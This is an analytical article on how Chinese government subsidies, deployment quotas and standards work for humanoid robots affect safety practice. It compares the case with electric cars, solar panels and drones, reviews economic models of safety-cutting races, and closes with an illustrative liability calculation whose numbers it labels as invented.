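# State-led competition in humanoid robotics and its effect on safety standards

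## What safety standards are and how competition could change them

In state-led competition in humanoid robotics, governments use money, targets, purchases or protection to push firms, regions or countries to compete in building and deploying robots of roughly human shape. In July 2026 China's industry ministry counted more than 400 Chinese humanoid models, over half of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), and a government programme aims to create the capacity to deploy them by the ten thousand. No international safety standard specifically for humanoids is in force yet; ISO 25785-1, intended for robots that must actively balance, is still in development. Competition might weaken safety practice, or it might give governments and firms reasons to write and share rules.

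### Embodied AI and humanoid robots

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025), in *Embodied AI*, a study of Chinese policy for the Carnegie Endowment, add that such systems make their own decisions and learn from the results of their actions. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in a policy paper also titled *Embodied AI*, describe it as combining the body of a classical robot, which has little autonomy, with the autonomy of a disembodied software agent. They concede that the term is partly marketing, used to distinguish recent work from ordinary robotics.

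"Humanoid robot" describes a shape, usually two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. A drone or a self-driving car can be embodied AI without resembling a person, while a humanoid that sits at a reception desk and waves at visitors, an example from Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, has hardly any intelligence. A draft guideline of August 2026 from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) requires a humanoid both to look human and to perform complex tasks autonomously, which would exclude the receptionist robot.

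The distinction between humanoids and embodied AI affects safety because a robot's body and its software create different hazards. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) gives the average height and weight of current humanoids as 163 cm and 66 kg. A machine that heavy can injure someone by falling, even if its software is simple. A learned control model can misinterpret a scene whether the robot has wheels, wings or legs. A standard for humanoids therefore covers only part of embodied AI, and a standard for AI software does not cover the risk of a robot falling on someone.

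Deciding which machines a humanoid standard should cover is also hard. Prather and Keller wrote for a study group of the IEEE, an international association of engineers, which declined to define the humanoid robot. A definition that requires legs, a head or a certain height excludes machines that most people would call humanoid, while one that accepts any human-like feature includes nearly everything. The group recommends sorting all robots by physical structure, behaviour and use. On its sample scale for mobility, a robot that stays upright when switched off is at level 1 and one that balances by stepping is at level 3, so two humanoids with identical arms and faces could be in different classes.

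ISO (2021) classifies robots by use in its robotics vocabulary. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable manipulator for automation in an industrial environment, while a service robot performs useful tasks for people or equipment in personal or professional settings. The same humanoid could be an industrial robot in a car plant and a service robot in a care home. ISO is now revising the vocabulary.

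### Who writes standards, and when they bind

A safety standard is a published technical document that sets requirements or tests meant to keep a product from harming people. A handful of bodies write most of those that concern robots:

- ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies, and its technical committee 299 handles robotics.
- The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes international standards for electrical and electronic technology and works closely with ISO.
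- In Europe the committees CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write the standards on which EU product law relies.
- In China the State Administration for Market Regulation issues national standards and also carries the title of Standardization Administration of China, while MIIT plans standards for the industries it oversees.

The rules on technical barriers to trade in the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* define a "technical regulation" as a document with which compliance is mandatory, and a "standard" as one with which it is not. The National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) uses "standard" for both, dividing national standards into mandatory ones (GB) and recommended ones (GB/T). Firms may not make, sell or import a product that fails a mandatory standard, so a GB standard is a technical regulation in WTO terms. The state "encourages"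 firms to adopt recommended standards but does not require it.

Most Chinese national standards are recommended rather than mandatory. Of 298 that the market regulator approved in one batch in September 2026, 27 (about 9%) were mandatory, as the state broadcaster CCTV reported in *市场监管总局批准发布一批重要国家标准* (2026). The mandatory ones included rules for mine equipment and fire protection, which is consistent with the statute reserving mandatory standards for matters such as health, the safety of life and property, and national security. China's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, are all recommended, according to Anhui News' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026).

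A voluntary standard can still become binding in several ways, most directly when a law cites it. According to Standards New Zealand's *Regulations and standards*, legislators can either make a standard compulsory or name it as one acceptable way to comply with a broader duty. The EU mostly does the second. Its laws set general safety requirements, and a product that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard that the EU has cited for this purpose) is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Makers may choose another method, but then they have to show that it works, and many find it cheaper to follow the standard.

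Private parties can have much the same effect. A factory owner can refuse to buy a robot that does not meet a named standard, and an insurer can refuse to cover one. Chinese law requires exported goods to meet the terms of the contract, so a foreign buyer who writes an ISO standard into a purchase order makes it binding on the Chinese maker for that sale. Chinese firms must also announce which standards they apply and are civilly liable if their products fall short, so a recommended standard binds a firm that publicly claims to follow it. But a firm can limit this obligation by announcing a standard it wrote itself, as long as that standard is no less strict than any mandatory national one.

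Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or declaration used to show that a product, such as a robot, meets a standard or law. ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes testing as measuring a product's characteristics, usually in a laboratory, inspection as regular checks against set criteria, and certification as written assurance from an independent body. ISO does not certify products itself. A maker's own declaration is the least demanding form of assessment and the cheapest, which matters when margins are thin.

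Testing humanoids against a safety standard may prove harder than writing one, and even a demanding standard would change little if no laboratory could test a robot against it. Perlo and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect existing consumer-safety laboratories, which test things like materials and locking mechanisms, to judge the safety of embodied AI. They also find no settled answer on which regulator should be responsible.

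### Erosion and shaping

The first hypothesis, erosion, is that competition leads to weaker requirements, poorer compliance, or the use of robots before any requirements cover them. A maker in a price war, where sustained price cuts push margins towards or below zero, might leave out a backup sensor or shorten its testing. A province that has invested in a local maker might inspect it less strictly, and a ministry with a deployment target might delay a rule that would slow deployment. These three mechanisms are separate, so each needs its own evidence.

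The second is shaping, in which competition leads to new, stricter or more widely shared requirements. Some reasons for this are already visible in robotics. Prather and Keller point out that manufacturers need clear criteria to prove their robots safe, and customers need assurance before they buy. Common interfaces also cut costs. In Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), E Lei, who heads standards work at the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, compares them to standard screw holes in cars, which save parts makers from having to study every vehicle separately. Regions that compete for factories evidently also compete for influence over standards. An Anhui research centre helped draft all six national standards, and Anhui News describes the province's aim as to "seize the right to speak on standards in cutting-edge fields".

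These motives favour standards in general, but only some of them favour safety. Standards that do nothing to prevent injuries can still give a province influence or save a parts maker money. MIIT's draft calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, covering capability tests, platforms and applications as well as safety governance. MIIT could meet that target with very little change in how often robots hurt people.

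According to Prather and Keller, a market without dedicated standards can either move ahead without adequate safety assurance or stagnate because buyers are unsure. Stagnation is bad for manufacturers, but it limits harm because cautious buyers keep robots out of crowded rooms. State support probably weakens this caution, since a buyer with a government target to meet or a subsidy to collect has less reason to wait for proof of safety.

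Competition can both erode and shape safety standards in the same industry, often in sequence. Products come into wide use before there are adequate rules, accidents follow, and the accidents lead to strict rules. To judge the overall effect, it helps to consider the whole sequence and ask whether the strict rules would have come anyway, or sooner, without the race, and how much harm people suffered in the meantime. The length of the delay can be a misleading measure of that harm because the number of robots in use may be growing. Suppose a rule arrives three years after wide use begins. A steady fleet of 10,000 robots accumulates 30,000 robot-years of use in that time, whereas a fleet that starts at 10,000 and doubles each year accumulates 70,000. At the same accident rate per robot-year, the growing fleet would have more than twice as many accidents.

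### Four things to measure

Four observable measures allow a comparison between industries and countries.

| Measure | Where to look | What erosion predicts | What shaping predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory lag | Time from wide use to the first binding safety rule written for the product | A long lag | A short lag, or a rule before wide use |
| Strictness of the requirement | Limits, test methods and exemptions in successive versions | Looser limits, more exemptions | Tighter limits, harder tests |
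| Actual compliance | Independent tests, inspections, recalls, accident records | More failures as prices fall | Fewer failures as buyers and regulators check |
| Agreement between countries | Shared texts and mutual recognition of test results | Rival or incompatible rules | Common rules |

Regulatory lag has long been normal in robotics. Aaron Prather, who chairs the IEEE group, said in ANSI's *IEEE announces study group to focus on humanoid robots standards needs* (2024) that standards organisations used to wait until a robot had reached the market, and that humanoids are developing too fast for that. E Lei says that older industries also mass-produced first and added standards later, and he presents the Chinese humanoid standards as a deliberate early start. These standards are early, but they are only recommended. Regulatory lag lasts until the first binding rule, so they do not end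 it.

How strict a standard is depends on its wording as well as its numbers. Beijing Daily calls 0.5 metres per second, about half an adult's strolling pace, a "safety red line" for humanoids near people, but it also describes the figure as a suggested maximum, and the standard containing it is voluntary. Wording can also vary within a single standard. The Chinese standard on motion control says that the cycle for computing whole-body movement "shall" last no more than 20 milliseconds, while the control cycle of each joint "should" last no more than one millisecond. Only the first limit is mandatory for a firm claiming to meet the standard.

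Compliance is the hardest of the four to observe, because firms know more about their failures than anyone else and have little reason to publish them. A low accident count may reflect safe products or poor reporting. International agreement can also be misleading, because countries can agree on a weak rule, and a country that departs from it may be stricter. Under the WTO's code for standards bodies, they should build on international standards that exist or are nearly complete, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. Where none exists, the first body to write a standard can set its own terms. According to its published notes, China's standard on robot decision-making does not adopt an international text because the drafters found no comparable standard abroad.

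### Why electric cars, solar panels and drones

Humanoids have been in use too briefly to show the long-term effects of state-led competition. Electric cars, solar panels and drones have longer histories of state-backed expansion, and in all three Chinese firms became leading suppliers to the world. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer compare humanoids with electric cars, and write that competition between provinces produced enormous waste and overcapacity but, over time, also real technological advances. Electric cars can catch fire with people inside, solar panels went through a price war and have faults that are mostly hard to notice, and one Chinese company, DJI, came to dominate the drone market.

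The comparison has limits, mainly because these products endanger different people. A battery fire endangers the people in the car and anyone nearby. A poor solar panel mostly costs its owner money, though electrical faults can start fires. Drones threaten people on the ground and other aircraft. A humanoid is most likely to hurt the workers beside it or, later, members of a household, some of whom never chose to be near it. Some defects are also easier to notice than others. Bystanders film burning cars, while discovering that a panel loses output too fast may take years and careful measurement. Humanoids are somewhere in between. A fall in a shopping centre is public at once, but only the company may know about a fall inside a factory, and a software fault may appear once and not recur when engineers look for it.

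Regulators also differ by product. Cars and drones came under authorities that already had powers over roads and airspace. The EU, as Perlo and colleagues describe, requires a remote pilot to take responsibility for each drone flight, and the United States requires drones to broadcast their identity and location. Solar panels depend more on private certification and on building and electrical codes. A humanoid can fall under machinery, workplace safety or consumer product law depending on where it is used, and it may move from one to another without a hardware change.

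## How governments push humanoid robots into use

China's national and local governments support humanoid robots at every stage from development to use in customers' workplaces. National and city funds invest in the makers, districts refund part of their costs, and state-owned companies provide places for the robots to work. Each programme sets its own conditions, most of which concern sales, performance or the number of robots more than safety.

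### Funds and subsidies

The largest funds are the least specific to robots. In March 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, announced a venture guidance fund meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan from local governments and private investors, but the money is for many technologies and will arrive over some 20 years. The city of Beijing has set aside 100 billion yuan for several industries. *今年我国人形机器人整机产品产量预计将突破10万台* (李, 2026) reports that a 60 billion yuan national AI fund has already begun to invest, but that fund covers the AI industry in general. Adding up these sums would greatly overstate what humanoid makers receive.

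District programmes show more clearly how public money reaches a firm. Minhang, a district of Shanghai, refunds up to 30% of what a company spends on developing core robot parts such as joints, sensors and chips, up to 30 million yuan. To qualify under *闵行区推进具身智能产业创新发展的若干政策措施* (Minhang economic commission, 2026), the company must own the intellectual property and already be selling the part. Minhang also pays up to 30% of the cost of computing power, capped at 5 million yuan a year, and supports companies that buy an embodied AI product from an unrelated firm, adapt it and put it to use. The development refund can fund a better force sensor or a cheaper joint. But because it depends on sales, a firm that delays a launch for further testing has to wait longer for the refund.

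Beijing rewards the first use of a new robot, even one that is still an engineering prototype. In *机器人创新产品首试首用奖励申报说明*, the city's economy and information technology bureau offers up to 500,000 yuan for a single product and up to 1 million for a system that combines several, capped at 2 million per firm per year. Applicants need a test report from an accredited laboratory covering the performance figures that the city's robot catalogue lists for that type of product. This is an outside check, but it covers safety only as far as the catalogue does. The bureau also excludes sales to traders and sales between firms with a shared owner or a cross-shareholding above 20%, presumably to stop makers from collecting awards for sham sales.

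Public money also pays for centres where robots practise. In April 2025 Beijing's Shijingshan district opened a 3,000-square-metre training centre where more than 100 humanoids rehearse jobs such as assembling parts, cleaning bathrooms and harvesting tomatoes. The district provides the premises and funding, and a robotics company provides the equipment and staff, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *3,000㎡! Beijing's First Humanoid Robot Data Training Center Inaugurated in Shijingshan* (2025). By October the district had a second centre more than three times the size, with 16 full-scale replicas of factories, homes and care facilities, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025).

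These centres mainly produce data. Language models learned from text that already existed, but nobody had systematically recorded physical work in a form that robots could learn from. Many regions have built centres to fill this gap, with mixed results. In August 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, and two partners reported in *具身智能训练场研究报告* that the centres duplicated one another's tasks, produced limited data and had not found a lasting business model. A robot in such a centre may count as output, or even as a sale, although it works in a mock-up.

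### The notice of June 2026

In June 2026 the central government went further. MIIT and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees the central state-owned companies, told public bodies to find real work for robots by the end of the year. Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026) explains that robots need experience in real workplaces to improve, but few customers want to go first. The government can solve this problem by instructing companies it owns to use the robots.

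The MIIT and SASAC notice, which 凤凰网科技 reproduced in *工信部、国资委启动2026年度人形机器人与具身智能实景实训专项行动* (2026), sets a goal of "capacity" for deployment on a scale of ten thousand machines, and it covers four-legged robots as well as humanoids. MIIT and SASAC could therefore declare success with far fewer than 10,000 humanoids in regular work. News reports generally gave a stricter goal of 10,000 humanoids. Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026), for example, describes a plan to put more than that number into commercial use. MIIT and SASAC also want more than 100 "high-value" uses, each a specific job in a specific kind of workplace.

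The notice requires each of ten regions to select at least 20 uses, and each participating state firm to select at least ten. The regions are the cities of Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, and the provinces of Guangdong, Hubei, Hunan, Jiangsu, Shandong, Sichuan and Zhejiang. Each region's choices must cover at least two of three fields (industry, services, and special work such as emergency rescue). Plans were due on 30 June and final reports on 30 November.

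For each use, the owner of the workplace forms a consortium with a robot maker or service provider, suppliers and research institutes. The owner opens the site, alters it as little as possible and supplies data about the work. The maker trains the robot there. The owner then tests the robot, and if it passes, the region or state firm promotes its use at the same company and at similar sites. China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* translates the slogan for this last step as "validate one, deploy a batch, drive a wider field".

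The notice's reporting form includes a sample entry from a factory that plans to deploy ten robots to plug test cables into finished battery packs. Workers doing this job risk electric arcs from connectors carrying several hundred volts. The robot must recognise connectors with at least 98% accuracy, position them to within half a millimetre, finish each cycle in 15 seconds and succeed at least 99% of the time.

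If every use employed ten robots, the ten regions' minimum of 200 uses would employ 2,000. Fifty state firms with ten uses each would add 5,000. To reach 10,000 robots, organisers would need larger sites or would have to repeat many uses from one site to the next. Under the form's rules, near-identical uses at different companies count as one, which limits one easy way to inflate the count.

The notice allocates no central budget and leaves provinces to pay through special funds and awards. It promises regions and companies with good results preferential treatment in later policies, projects and standards, so a province that deploys many robots could gain influence over the rules for them. *两部门启动实景实训行动* (Guo, 2026) reports that Wei Kai, who heads CAICT's AI institute, expects the programme to bring robot makers orders quickly and eventually to solve the problem of robots that customers find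 hard to use or are afraid to use. Some of that fear is presumably reasonable caution, which quotas weaken.

### What the notice requires on safety

The safety provisions are spread through the notice and fall to different parties:

- Makers are to improve collision detection, force limits, emergency braking and "black box" recorders, so that robots are safe to use among people.
- The workplace owner, or a third party that it hires, writes the test procedure and the pass marks. The resulting report must assess safety and reliability along with success rate, efficiency and cost.
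- Regions and state firms must set up a system of risk warnings for large deployments, and in fast-changing fields leave room for upgrades and withdrawal.
- Where an industry has its own entry or safety rules, the organisers must consult the regulator responsible.
- Robots should carry a traceable identity, and provinces are to explore insurance for them.

The second provision matters most because it requires a safety assessment before wider deployment, which should keep a robot that fails in one factory from being used in others. But the company that decides what counts as passing may be a state firm that has to find ten uses by November, and it does not have to hire an outside tester. The notice sets no numerical limit on force or speed and names no standard, so two state firms could approve the same robot on quite different evidence. It also does not require anyone to report accidents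 to the ministries.

The agencies also expect the programme to produce some of the rules. They ask regions and firms to use their experience to write procedures for approving products as safe, dividing responsibility for maintenance and handling emergencies. Letting deployment shape the rules has an advantage, since people who have run robots in a warehouse probably write better procedures than people who have not. But the first workers to share a floor with the robots do so before those procedures exist.

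Traceability has advanced further. In June 2026 Beijing launched a platform that gives each humanoid a unique identity from development to recycling, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). MIIT's standards committee for humanoids led the work. After an injury, the identity number can help investigators find other robots with the same part or software, though it does not prevent injuries itself.

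At a press conference on 19 October 2026, Wei Wei, who heads MIIT's science and technology department, promised stronger monitoring and testing of product quality, cybersecurity and data security (Zhang 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). By then Chinese firms had made tens of thousands of humanoids.

### How many robots there are, and what they do

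Output has grown very quickly. Estimates for 2025 range from about 12,800 humanoids made in China to about 17,000 shipped, the figure Guo gives, and MIIT counted more than 40,000 made in the first half of 2026 alone. China Daily's *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year* (2026) reported the ministry's full-year forecast of more than 100,000 in July, and Wei repeated it in October. Meeting it would require about 10,000 robots a month in the second half, up from fewer than 7,000 a month in the first. Official plans had expected much less. In 北京市科委's *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）*, the city of Beijing aimed for a total of just over 10,000 machines by 2027.

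Independent figures are considerably lower. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first three quarters, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). That implies about 22,000 worldwide in the first half, a little over half of what MIIT counted for China alone. Some of the gap may be robots that makers had built but not shipped, or kept for their own data collection. Counterpoint and MIIT may also define humanoids differently, for example by including or leaving out wheeled and child-sized models.

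Smaller models have sharply lowered the starting price of humanoid robots. Unitree, based in Hangzhou, launched its G1 from 99,000 yuan in May 2024 and the lighter R1 from 39,900 yuan in July 2025. In October 2025 the Beijing firm Noetix offered the child-sized Bumi for just under 10,000 yuan. This 90% drop over 17 months compares different machines, so it does not measure the change in price of a robot fit for factory work. The cheaper models also mean that unit counts increasingly include robots that no factory would use.

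Making a robot takes much less time than fitting it to a job, so putting 10,000 robots into regular work is harder than production in the tens of thousands may suggest. Agibot, a Shanghai company, had made 15,000 humanoids by June 2026 and expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots over the year, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). It planned to deploy 100 of one model, the G2, in factories in the third quarter. The company's first factory workstation took about four months to set up. A consortium that started when plans were due on 30 June and needed as long would have had one month left before its final report to copy the result elsewhere.

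Reliability is another obstacle. At the 99% success rate in the notice's sample entry, a robot working without a break at 15 seconds a cycle would attempt 1,920 connections in an eight-hour shift and could fail at about 19 of them. Someone has to deal with each failure, which may mean approaching both the robot and a high-voltage connector. In demonstrations, engineers can choose the task and repeat it until it works. MIIT's explanation of the notice, *实景实训推动人形机器人从“能用”跨越到“好用”* (2026), describes the goal as a shift from "kung fu mode" to "work mode" and lists continuing weaknesses in AI models, robot bodies, fit with the workplace and data from real machines. Analysts at Haitong International, a securities firm, think the main constraint has moved from mechanics to robots' ability to understand their surroundings, make decisions independently and cope with unfamiliar situations.

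Shao Hao, who directs the robotics lab at the phone maker Vivo, told Tian, in *China fast tracks humanoid robots and embodied AI into industry*, that the six-month timetable is short, but that a concentrated effort could help companies agree sooner on designs that work.

The October briefing reported that, six weeks before the final reports were due, makers and users were testing or deploying robots in more than 300 priority uses, including warehousing, catering, retail and household services. That is well above the target of 100, but the figure combines trials with regular work, and the briefing gave no total for the robots involved. If each use involved ten robots, 300 uses would mean 3,000 robots.

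Counterpoint attributes most of the third-quarter growth to robots that serve consumers in parks, shops and other public places. The notice's validation tests apply to the uses that regions and state firms select, so a shop that rents a humanoid to greet customers does not have to run them unless its use is on one of those lists. The people near such a robot are members of the public, including children, who have not been trained to work with robots.

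### Too many similar makers

China's planning agency, the NDRC, had already warned of the risks of this expansion in November 2025. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said China had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. She warned against letting very similar products flood the market and leave less room for research, and called for clearer rules on how firms enter and leave the industry.

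Low average sales explain her concern. Guo counts more than 140 makers and 330 models in 2025. That year's 17,000 shipments averaged about 120 robots per maker and 50 per model. The leading firms sold thousands, so most of the others must have sold far fewer than the average. These makers have few robots over which to spread the fixed cost of a test programme. Many will probably merge or close once investment slows, and their customers could be left with robots that nobody updates or repairs.

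The number of models kept growing despite the warning and passed 400 by the middle of 2026. The warning may have influenced the June notice, in which MIIT and SASAC tell regions to avoid crowding into the same kinds of uses. But the notice also gives ten regions the same minimum to meet and rewards the best performers, which encourages each region to support its own makers. MIIT does want the regions to share what they learn. Tang (2026), in *Training Initiative for Humanoid Robots, Embodied Intelligence*, reports that officials see common training sites as a way to avoid duplicated work.

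### Programmes in other countries

Other governments mostly pay for research and AI development, and let customers decide whether to use the robots. South Korea comes closest to China's approach. Its trade ministry brought companies and universities together in the K-Humanoid Alliance in April 2025, and expected public and private investment of more than 1 trillion won (about $700 million) by 2030. In late 2025, Japan's government planned to spend about 1 trillion yen (over $6 billion) over five years on domestic AI models, with robot control as a major purpose. The European Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 put about €1 billion towards AI use in many industries, including robotics. As with China's largest funds, only part of the Japanese and European money is for robots, and even less is for humanoids.

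In the United States, private capital is the main source of funding for humanoid robots. Figure, a humanoid maker in California, raised more than $1 billion in a single funding round in September 2025. That was more than the minimum South Korea expected from public and private sources combined by 2030. Tesla funds its Optimus humanoid from its own business. At the end of 2025, the federal government had no programme requiring public bodies to find work for humanoids, although the Commerce Department was discussing support with robot makers.

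Private investors are important in China too. Embodied AI firms raised $2.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Caixin, and on 1 June regulators approved Unitree's plan to raise 4.2 billion yuan in a share offering. These investors also want to see robots in use, and an order from a state firm gives them evidence of demand. American start-ups have to find that demand among private customers.

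## When a race lowers spending on safety and when it does not

A robot maker that spends more on safety has to charge more, launch later or accept a lower profit. Much of the benefit goes to others, such as workers and bystanders. Whether competition makes this trade-off worse depends on what the maker gains by being early or cheap, and on how much of the harm it has to pay for. Formal models help separate these influences. Most concern companies racing to build very powerful AI, so some of their assumptions fit robot makers badly.

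### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

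Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ. The gain from winning rather than losing is e times the safety level. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster in the one case in n that the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(e·n), so each team chooses that level, or complete safety if the figure exceeds 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose 0.5 and the probability of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the probability is 80%. If e is only 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five still run a 60% risk.

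A race can be more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. In the two-team example, this knowledge raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 67%. The leader can take precautions only up to the point where the runner-up would gain by cutting its own and overtaking, so it can take few when the race is close. Adding teams usually increases the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

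The model's link between safety and speed fits robot makers well, because a maker that shortens its tests can launch sooner. Its assumption of a single winner does not fit, because many makers sell humanoids at the same time and one that launches second can still find customers. An injury also does not end the business for everyone, as a disaster does in the model. On the other hand, Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's safety level, whereas a robot from the thirtieth-largest maker can hurt someone too. The model may describe Chinese regions better than firms, since the June 2026 notice rewards the regions with the best results.

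### Cheaper inputs and the safety tax

Governments also make inputs cheaper, for example through Minhang's refunds for robot parts and computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how such support affects safety. Developers in the model buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning, and a disaster harms every developer. The "safety tax" is the extra cost of a safe system over an equally capable unsafe one. The parameter θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

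For identical developers, cheaper computing power lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β. Here α measures how strongly safety responds to spending, β measures how strongly performance responds to spending, and θ measures how strongly higher performance reduces safety. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and each developer quadruples its spending on both safety and performance. Performance doubles. The extra safety spending alone would double the odds of avoiding a disaster, but the higher performance divides those odds by 2 to the power θ. Overall, the odds fall by about 29% if θ is 1.5 and rise by about 41% if θ is 0.5.

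A subsidy for one developer has less predictable effects. A very large subsidy makes the outcome almost certainly safe, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A small one may intensify the race. Even support for the more cautious of two developers often lowers safety if they differ only a little, because the rival spends less on safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving many numerical cases and did not prove that they hold in general. Their model also leaves out firms entering and leaving the market, which is a serious gap for an industry with so many newcomers.

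θ for robots probably depends on the type of improvement. A stronger arm can do more work but also more damage, while better vision helps a robot both work and avoid people. Jensen and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars. The safety tax is lower because buyers are unlikely to want a car that performs well but is unsafe, and it rises when the car is allowed to drive on city streets as well as highways. The equivalent step for a humanoid is moving from a fenced area to a floor it shares with people.

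### Rivals, prizes and ordinary accidents

The effect of public money on safety may depend on the number of competitors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but above a critical number of firms it also raises risk. Below that number, the extra money can improve safety because firms can afford to spend on both, as UChicago News explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. China's humanoid industry looks more like the case with many firms, although the model concerns a race to human-level AI and gives no critical number for robots.

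A firm may hurry because it wants a prize or because others bear much of the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these motives in an illustrative scenario with three AI labs. The labs complete a critical stage of development in 18 months if they race and in 69 months under a common rule. If racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, removing the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. If racing carries a 25% risk, it closes 69%. When Gan averages over both orders of removing the motives, these shares fall to 65% and 44%, so the prize matters a great deal but its exact contribution is uncertain. Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds all three.

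Fear of a shared disaster can restrain rivals without any rule, but only if the danger to them is large enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that would both lose all future profits in a disaster, and consider two outcomes, racing and holding back. Only racing is stable at low risk, and only holding back is stable at high risk. At intermediate risk, the firms may do either. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. Ordinary robot injuries cost the industry far less than all its future profits, so such fear is unlikely to slow robot makers.

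People may also respond to rivals more than to risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but increased the player's own risk of a setback, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. Unsafe choices were about as common at 60% as at 90%. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it when behind, although this result was significant in only some versions of the analysis. Both patterns come from exploratory analysis done after the planned hypotheses failed, and the participants were not managers of robot companies.

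Competition can increase spending on preventing ordinary accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models firms that use the same AI model and pay for its accidents through fines or lost reputation. Each firm can take sales from its rivals by reducing these costs, so together they generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits. But competition also reduces profits, which can lower total safety investment. The supplier of the shared AI model may spend too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit. A company that sells control software to several robot makers would be in a similar position.

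Tsoy's assumption that firms pay for their accidents is crucial. Drug companies compete intensely to be first, yet according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) they rarely sacrifice safety to win. They need approval before they can sell a drug, they face liability afterwards, and doctors and patients strongly prefer proven products.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much these conditions can matter. All its numbers are invented. A maker spends s dollars per robot on safety, and each robot works for one year. The probability that it injures someone that year is 0.02·exp(−s/2000), which starts at 2% and halves with every additional $1,386. An injury costs $1 million in total, and the maker pays a share L of it. The maker therefore chooses s to minimise:

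s + L × 1,000,000 × 0.02·exp(−s/2000)

The maker should keep spending on safety until the last dollar saves one dollar in expected payments. That happens when 10L·exp(−s/2000) = 1, which gives s = 2000·ln(10L). If L is 0.1 or less, the maker spends nothing on safety.

With L = 1, the maker spends about $4,605 per robot and the injury rate is 0.002. With L = 0.25, it spends about $1,833 and the rate is 0.008. The lower share cuts the maker's cost, including expected payments, from $6,605 to $3,833 per robot. But the total cost to everyone rises to $9,833, because victims and others bear most of the harm. In practice, L could be low when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety in these cases.

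A flat subsidy, which the government pays for every robot sold, leaves s unchanged because it reduces the maker's cost by the same amount whether the robot is safe or dangerous. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) distinguishes between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. If care stays the same, harm grows in proportion to activity. With L = 0.25, a subsidy that triples sales from 1,000 to 3,000 robots triples injuries from 8 to 24 a year.

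If the government instead offers a conditional subsidy, paid only when the injury rate is at most 0.001, a maker that wants the money must raise s to about $5,991. The subsidy has to cover the maker's extra cost, which weaker liability increases from about $386 per robot at L = 1 to $2,409 at L = 0.25. A 30% refund of safety spending falls in between, raising s to about $2,546.

| Invented case | Robots | Safety spending per robot | Injury rate | Injuries a year |
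|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker pays the full cost of injuries | 1,000 | $4,605 | 0.002 | 2 |
| Maker pays a quarter | 1,000 | $1,833 | 0.008 | 8 |
| Maker pays a quarter, flat subsidy triples sales | 3,000 | $1,833 | 0.008 | 24 |
| Maker pays a quarter, 30% refund on safety spending | 1,000 | $2,546 | 0.0056 | 5.6 |
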